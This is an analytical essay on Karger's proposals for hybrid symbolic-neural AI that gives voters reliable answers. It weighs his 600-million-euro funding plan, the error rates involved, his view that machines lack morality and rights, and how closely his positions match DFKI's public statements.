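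Karger asks for scrutiny of every output, but voters who rarely find errors may soon stop checking. Suppose an answer about a party's tax plans makes ten claims, each 98 per cent likely to be right. If the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of such answers contain at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18), so a voter who checks all ten claims will usually find nothing wrong. Better chatbots could therefore make people less careful while some errors remain. Karger doesn't consider links to sources, which make checking easier, or the option of checking only the one or two claims that would change a person's vote.

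To show what changing people's habits would cost, Karger imagines a campaign that warns voters about chatbots. Germany had over 60 million eligible voters in the 2025 federal election, and at ten euros each the campaign would cost 600 million euros, the same sum he wants for research. He gives no source for the ten euros, saying only that the amount would not seem excessive. At one euro each, the campaign would cost 60 million. His estimate also includes the more than ten million people who did not vote and everyone who never asks a chatbot about politics. He assumes that costs rise with each person reached, although a television spot costs much the same to make for one million viewers as for fifty million. He does not estimate how many people would change their behaviour, or for how long.

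Karger argues that improving the tool works better than changing people's behaviour, and trials with students give this some support. Contractor and Reyes describe two experiments in which students received written guidance on using AI. In Gallegos's experiment, later test scores rose by 0.22 standard deviations. In Franco and colleagues' experiment, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam. In Turkey, Bastani and colleagues largely removed the harm by making the program give hints. Written advice can work, and it costs far less than ten euros a head to distribute, but a software change reaches every user and doesn't rely on their self-discipline.

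Karger weighs the cost of the campaign against the harm of an election result that voters later regret because they feel badly informed, as he says happened after the 2016 Brexit referendum. ChatGPT did not exist then, so the example shows that voters can feel misled without chatbots. How much chatbots add to the problem depends on how often they misstate the parties' positions and how many voters rely on them, and Karger gives no figure for either.

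## What does Karger want built instead, and does DFKI say the same?

In the 2025 essay, Karger sketches one possible design for a better tool. A large language model would do what it does well, which is to split the user's request into smaller tasks and, at the end, put the answer into words. In between, symbolic AI and knowledge graphs, rather than the language model, would draw the conclusions and verify them.

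### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks whether people in Saarland could vote in the first Bundestag election. An ordinary chatbot would generate a likely answer straight away. In the hybrid system, the language model would turn the question into two look-ups and a comparison: when Saarland joined the Federal Republic, when the election took place, and which came first. The knowledge graph supplies the dates, 1 January 1957 and 14 August 1949. A symbolic program applies the rule that a state's residents could vote only if the state belonged to the Federal Republic on election day, and derives "no". The language model then writes a sentence with the answer and both dates. A user who asks why can see the two facts and the rule that produced the answer.

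Errors can enter at both ends of the chain, where the language model translates the question and words the answer. "People in Saarland" might mean people from Saarland who had moved to Mainz. If the model turns the question into a query about the state parliament, the symbolic program will correctly answer the wrong question. Suppose the model translates 97 per cent of questions correctly and words 99 per cent of the answers correctly. If the errors are independent, the whole chain works only about 96 per cent of the time (0.97 × 0.99), however good the logic in the middle. The system could show users its translation and ask them to confirm it, but then a person has to check its work again, which is the burden Karger wants to relieve.

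Knowledge graphs also have gaps. If the graph contains no joining date for Saarland, the program must not conclude that Saarland never joined. Treating every missing entry as false works for a railway timetable, where an unlisted train doesn't run, but not for history. In Müller's interview *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards* (2026), Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, says that uncertain, vague and incomplete information has posed the same open problems for twenty years. He sees no way to solve them without experts and users who fill the gaps from their own knowledge.

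In the 2024 essay, Karger raises a related research question: can a chain of reasoning combine statements presented as true with statements that are only probable, without endangering the conclusion? Logic guarantees a conclusion only if all the premises are true. If a conclusion rests on three independent premises, each 95 per cent likely, the chance that all three hold is about 86 per cent. A hybrid system could calculate that figure and show it to the user, which would be more honest than a chatbot's uniformly confident tone, but the conclusion would still be only probable. Karger says nobody knows yet whether the research will succeed.

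### Which systems already work this way?

Some systems already divide the work in a similar way. A chatbot that searches the web gets its facts from outside the model, though the model still draws the conclusion. When a chatbot writes and runs a short program to add up a column of figures, the computer does the arithmetic exactly. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis came even closer to Karger's design, because Lean checked every step. It also avoided the translation problem, since Lean's standard library already contained the hypothesis in checkable form.

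*Wie KI sich in der Welt orientiert*, DFKI's magazine for August 2026, describes two further examples. In the ActGPT project, generative AI analyses an instruction to a robot, such as moving an object to a certain place. The system then states the goals and physical constraints in a purpose-built formal language, and a conventional solver calculates a movement that the robot can carry out. In Bespoke OLAP, from a team at TU Darmstadt, a model such as Claude or GPT writes a small database program for the queries that a company runs repeatedly. An automatic test looks for errors and measures the speed, and the model revises the code in response. In the team's tests, the finished programs ran 10 to 60 times faster than established databases.

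In all these cases, someone can define success exactly. A robot's movement either obeys the laws of physics or it doesn't, and a database query has a correct result. Tests give a weaker guarantee than proofs, because they cover only the cases someone tried. Nobody has a comparable way to check the claim that a pension reform will help young people.

DFKI has also built large knowledge graphs, but for a single field. With its spin-off intelligentX, it has mapped hundreds of millions of links between genes, proteins, drugs and diseases. AI systems search the graphs for unknown connections, and the links help doctors judge whether a result is plausible. A chatbot for voters would need reliable entries on taxes, schools, defence and any other campaign topic.

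Work at DFKI also gives a reason for caution about explanations. Several models may predict equally well but yield different explanations, so a researcher can use software to search for the model whose explanation suits a preferred story. DFKI reports that Sebastian Vollmer's team calls this "X-hacking" and recommends publishing the range of possible explanations and documenting the whole process. Karger's design is less exposed to this problem because its reasons are the steps that lead to the answer, rather than an account of a finished model. But someone still has to choose the facts and rules, and in politics people would argue about that choice.

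### A pocket calculator for the 2029 election

Karger's 2026 essay proposes a programme to build reliable AI. He wants Germany to provide 600 million euros through a public-private partnership and to spend it mainly on people. Preparation was to start in April 2026 and take nine months. Research would run from January 2027 to December 2028, in time for the campaign before the 2029 federal election. Voters could then use a machine that gives "demonstrably correct answers" and rely on it as they rely on a pocket calculator to work out whether they can afford a mortgage.

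Karger doesn't break the budget down, and he concedes that scientific breakthroughs are hard to plan and that nobody can say precisely what the research would cost. The 600 million euros and the date are therefore more a political challenge to researchers than a forecast of what they need.

No published reply to the proposal, and no funding for it, had come to light by early December 2026, a month before the research was supposed to begin. The German government does fund related work on a smaller scale. On 2 March 2026 the research ministry (BMFTR) announced support for new foundations of AI in *New Funding Strengthens the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The scheme's *Call for proposal* supports projects that join machine learning with symbolic knowledge, causal models or physical simulations, and excludes those that merely scale up large models. Each project can receive up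 to 2 million euros over three years, so Karger's budget equals 300 maximum-size grants. The federal roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), also singles out hybrid approaches in its plans for basic research. Both support Karger's general direction, but nothing links them to his essay.

A larger German programme has other priorities. In July 2026 the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND (2026), chose ten European teams for a 125-million-euro competition that ends in autumn 2028, almost exactly when Karger's programme would. To qualify, a team had to promise at least a tenfold improvement on an essential measure, such as energy use or the amount of data needed. The teams' work includes robotics, continual learning and automated science, and SPRIND describes none of them as building symbolic or hybrid AI. Karger is asking for nearly five times as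 much money for one goal. That is still modest for the industry, since SPRIND mentions two European start-ups that each raised more than a billion dollars in a single early funding round.

The calculator is a harder standard to apply than it looks. Karger sensibly asks only that answers match the facts known at the time, and he distinguishes fact from opinion. But even his mortgage example involves more than arithmetic. A calculator can work out that the monthly payment on a loan of 300,000 euros over 30 years at 4 per cent interest is about 1,432 euros. It can't determine whether the buyer can afford that, because the answer depends on future income, illness and repairs.

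On political questions, a good hybrid system could quote a party's manifesto to show whether it promises a tax cut. Karger also wants voters to learn whether a party's positions contradict one another, which can depend on a forecast. Suppose a party promises 10 billion euros in tax cuts and 5 billion in extra spending, with no new debt and no savings elsewhere. Those promises are compatible only if economic growth brings in another 15 billion. Karger also wants voters to find out whether statements are "superficial" or "unsuitable for the development of the community", but these are political judgements that no proof can settle.

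A machine that answered only the factual part would be useful, provided it marked clearly where the facts end. If it also presented judgements as if they were as reliable as a calculator's results, it could do more harm than today's chatbots, because its makers would have told voters they need not check its answers. If the machine were publicly funded, political parties would also have reason to fight over who fills the knowledge graph.

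### Why does Karger deny machines morality and rights?

Karger's 2024 essay begins with Tomasello's research on infants. From about nine months, a child follows a parent's gaze to an object and starts to understand that the parent has intentions like its own. Karger argues that this ability to take another's point of view rests on feeling. People understand fear or desire in others because they have felt it themselves. Machines lack such experiences, which philosophers call "qualia", so they have no point of view of their own and cannot adopt someone else's.

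Karger argues, quoting Freud, that morality restrains drives and, quoting Hume, that it depends on caring about right and wrong. In his view, a machine has no greed to restrain and no feeling for virtue, so moral demands have no effect on it. Because it also cannot suffer, he concludes that it has no rights, not even a right to electricity, and that people may take it apart or melt it down. He directs ethical questions about AI to developers, providers, users and regulators.

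Since appeals to conscience won't work, Karger wants detailed laws and specifications to govern what machines do. People may do whatever the law does not forbid, but he thinks this is not enough for machines because they differ so much from people in strength, endurance and speed. This is a good point, since a rule that tolerates one person photographing passers-by may be a bad rule for a machine that can photograph everyone in a city. But nobody can write down every exception to detailed rules, which is an old problem in symbolic AI. Human law deals with this through terms such as "reasonable care", which judges interpret, and a machine would need some substitute for that judgement.

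The conclusion about rights rests on the premise that machines feel nothing, which Karger treats as certain. Philosophers such as Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, who work on the moral status of animals and AI, argue that people should take precautions in proportion to any realistic chance that a being can suffer, without waiting for certainty. One can accept this without believing that today's chatbots feel pain. Karger himself writes that there is no promising way yet to explain feeling in physical terms, which supports part of their case. Without such an explanation, nobody can be sure which systems could never feel.

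Karger could reply that a chatbot's talk of pain merely imitates human texts. That is a strong reason to disregard such talk as evidence, but it leaves open whether a machine can feel pain. His view of responsibility is safer because it doesn't depend on the answer. People are responsible for what their dogs do even though dogs can suffer, and a company could likewise remain responsible for a machine that turned out to feel something.

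### Which dangers do the essays leave out?

Karger sees a welcome side effect in the 2024 argument, which is that it frees people from marketing promises and from "visually stunning dystopia". A machine without desires has no urge to rule anyone. This rules out the resentful robots in films, but a machine can do great harm without wanting anything. Karger partly admits this in the same essay when he warns that a machine built to optimise a single criterion could cause a social disaster. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI often mean this kind of failure, where a capable system optimises for a badly chosen goal.

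Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of DFKI, had been just as dismissive in a 2015 interview with Computerwoche, a German IT magazine. He called it science fiction to claim that AI could take on a life of its own and threaten humanity, and said that AI had not even reached preschool level in everyday intelligence. But he warned that cyberattacks on AI systems may go unnoticed because the software is so complex, and that terrorists or financial criminals may misuse the technology. He also said that nobody should rely completely on large programs, because they almost always contain errors. Logical proofs could rule out such errors, he said, but only in small, safety-critical modules.

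Wahlster also insisted that AI systems explain their recommendations, since people bear the responsibility. In his example, a system in a nuclear power station recommends an emergency shutdown, and the operator asks why. Wahlster said the operator should not follow the recommendation if he or she doesn't understand the explanation at all. This seems backwards for a shutdown, because ignoring a correct alarm could be far worse than obeying a false one. Anyone who requires explanations also needs to say what people should do when they have no time to understand them.

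Karger writes almost nothing in his essays about cyberattacks, crime or the loss of human control. In the 2026 essay he notes that synthetic videos have become almost indistinguishable from real films and predicts that they will win a large share of the market for adult entertainment, but he doesn't mention fraud or faked evidence. He quotes the interim AI safety report in two essays, both times only on scaling. Three weeks after the 2025 essay, DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) summarised the final version and listed criminal misuse, bias, breaches of privacy, environmental damage and a possible loss of control, which it called controversial. Antonio Krüger, DFKI's chief executive and the German representative among the 96 experts involved, saw the greatest danger in faulty AI that gradually influences society. Karger's omission of the other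 risks is therefore a choice of emphasis that Krüger partly shares, but DFKI did tell its readers about them.

### How close is Karger to DFKI's public line?

Karger's title *The Brain is not the Benchmark — Humans are* fits DFKI's slogan, *KI für den Menschen* ("AI for people"), well, but so would almost any other view of AI. The institute's statements on particular questions are more informative.

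Karger and DFKI agree most closely on hybrid AI. In the August 2026 magazine, DFKI complains that large generative systems are too unreliable for critical uses and recommends "hybrid, neuro-explicit AI" instead. Krüger writes there that its promise lies in combining the strengths of probabilistic and deductive methods, not merely in enlarging existing models. The English edition, DFKI's *How AI orients to the real world*, garbles this into almost the opposite, that the promise "lies in scaling up existing models". Sonntag likewise told Müller that language models will keep getting better at reasoning, but that tasks that need guarantees will still require symbolic methods.

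Karger and DFKI differ on how much one machine should do. DFKI favours small, specialised models and puts reliability under real conditions above generality. Sonntag defends "weak AI", meaning systems with limited duties whose results experts check and correct where necessary, for example when a program looks for malignant tissue in an image. Karger's election machine would have to answer questions on any political subject for people who are not experts and no longer check the answers. In 2019 Karger also preferred assistants for particular tasks, and Sonntag is closer to that view than Karger is in 2026. Sonntag's version is also easier to build, because a narrow task makes the translation and the gaps in the knowledge base more manageable.

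DFKI is more enthusiastic than Karger when it addresses industry. In a joint interview in DFKI's November 2025 magazine, Krüger compares AI to electricity and the steam engine and calls it "more than a tool". Andreas Dengel, who heads the Kaiserslautern site, stresses close contact with users and joint laboratories where company staff work with DFKI researchers. In the same issue, DFKI promises farmers "reliable certainty" from a harvest forecast that was over 90 per cent accurate for wheat in the United States. The forecast may be very useful, but by Karger's standard it is only possibly correct. In DFKI's *AI as a Transformer*, a press release for the Hannover trade fair in April 2026, Krüger urges companies that don't yet use AI in their products and processes to start now or risk falling behind. Karger would hardly object to tools that experts supervise, but he places more emphasis on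 what the tools cannot yet do.

DFKI's leading figures don't entirely agree on regulation either. Krüger said in January 2025 that Germany and Europe should invest more in safety technology and not rely on regulation alone to contain the risks. Sonntag told Müller that society is deploying capable systems faster than it can build safeguards, and that good regulation gives society time to develop those safeguards. Karger's 2024 call for detailed rules fits Sonntag's position, but in his 2026 essay Karger relies on research and doesn't say what should happen to unreliable chatbots in the meantime.

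DFKI depends on project funding, so it would have an obvious interest in a programme like Karger's. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 22 public grants for 2025, totalling about 71 million euros. Karger's programme would be worth more than eight times that amount, and it would be a public-private partnership, as DFKI is. But Karger doesn't propose DFKI as the recipient, and he is not among the seven people listed in the register as representing DFKI's interests. The institute's need for money also doesn't make hybrid AI a bad idea. Outside researchers could test the claim by giving a hybrid system and an ordinary chatbot the same questions and counting the errors.
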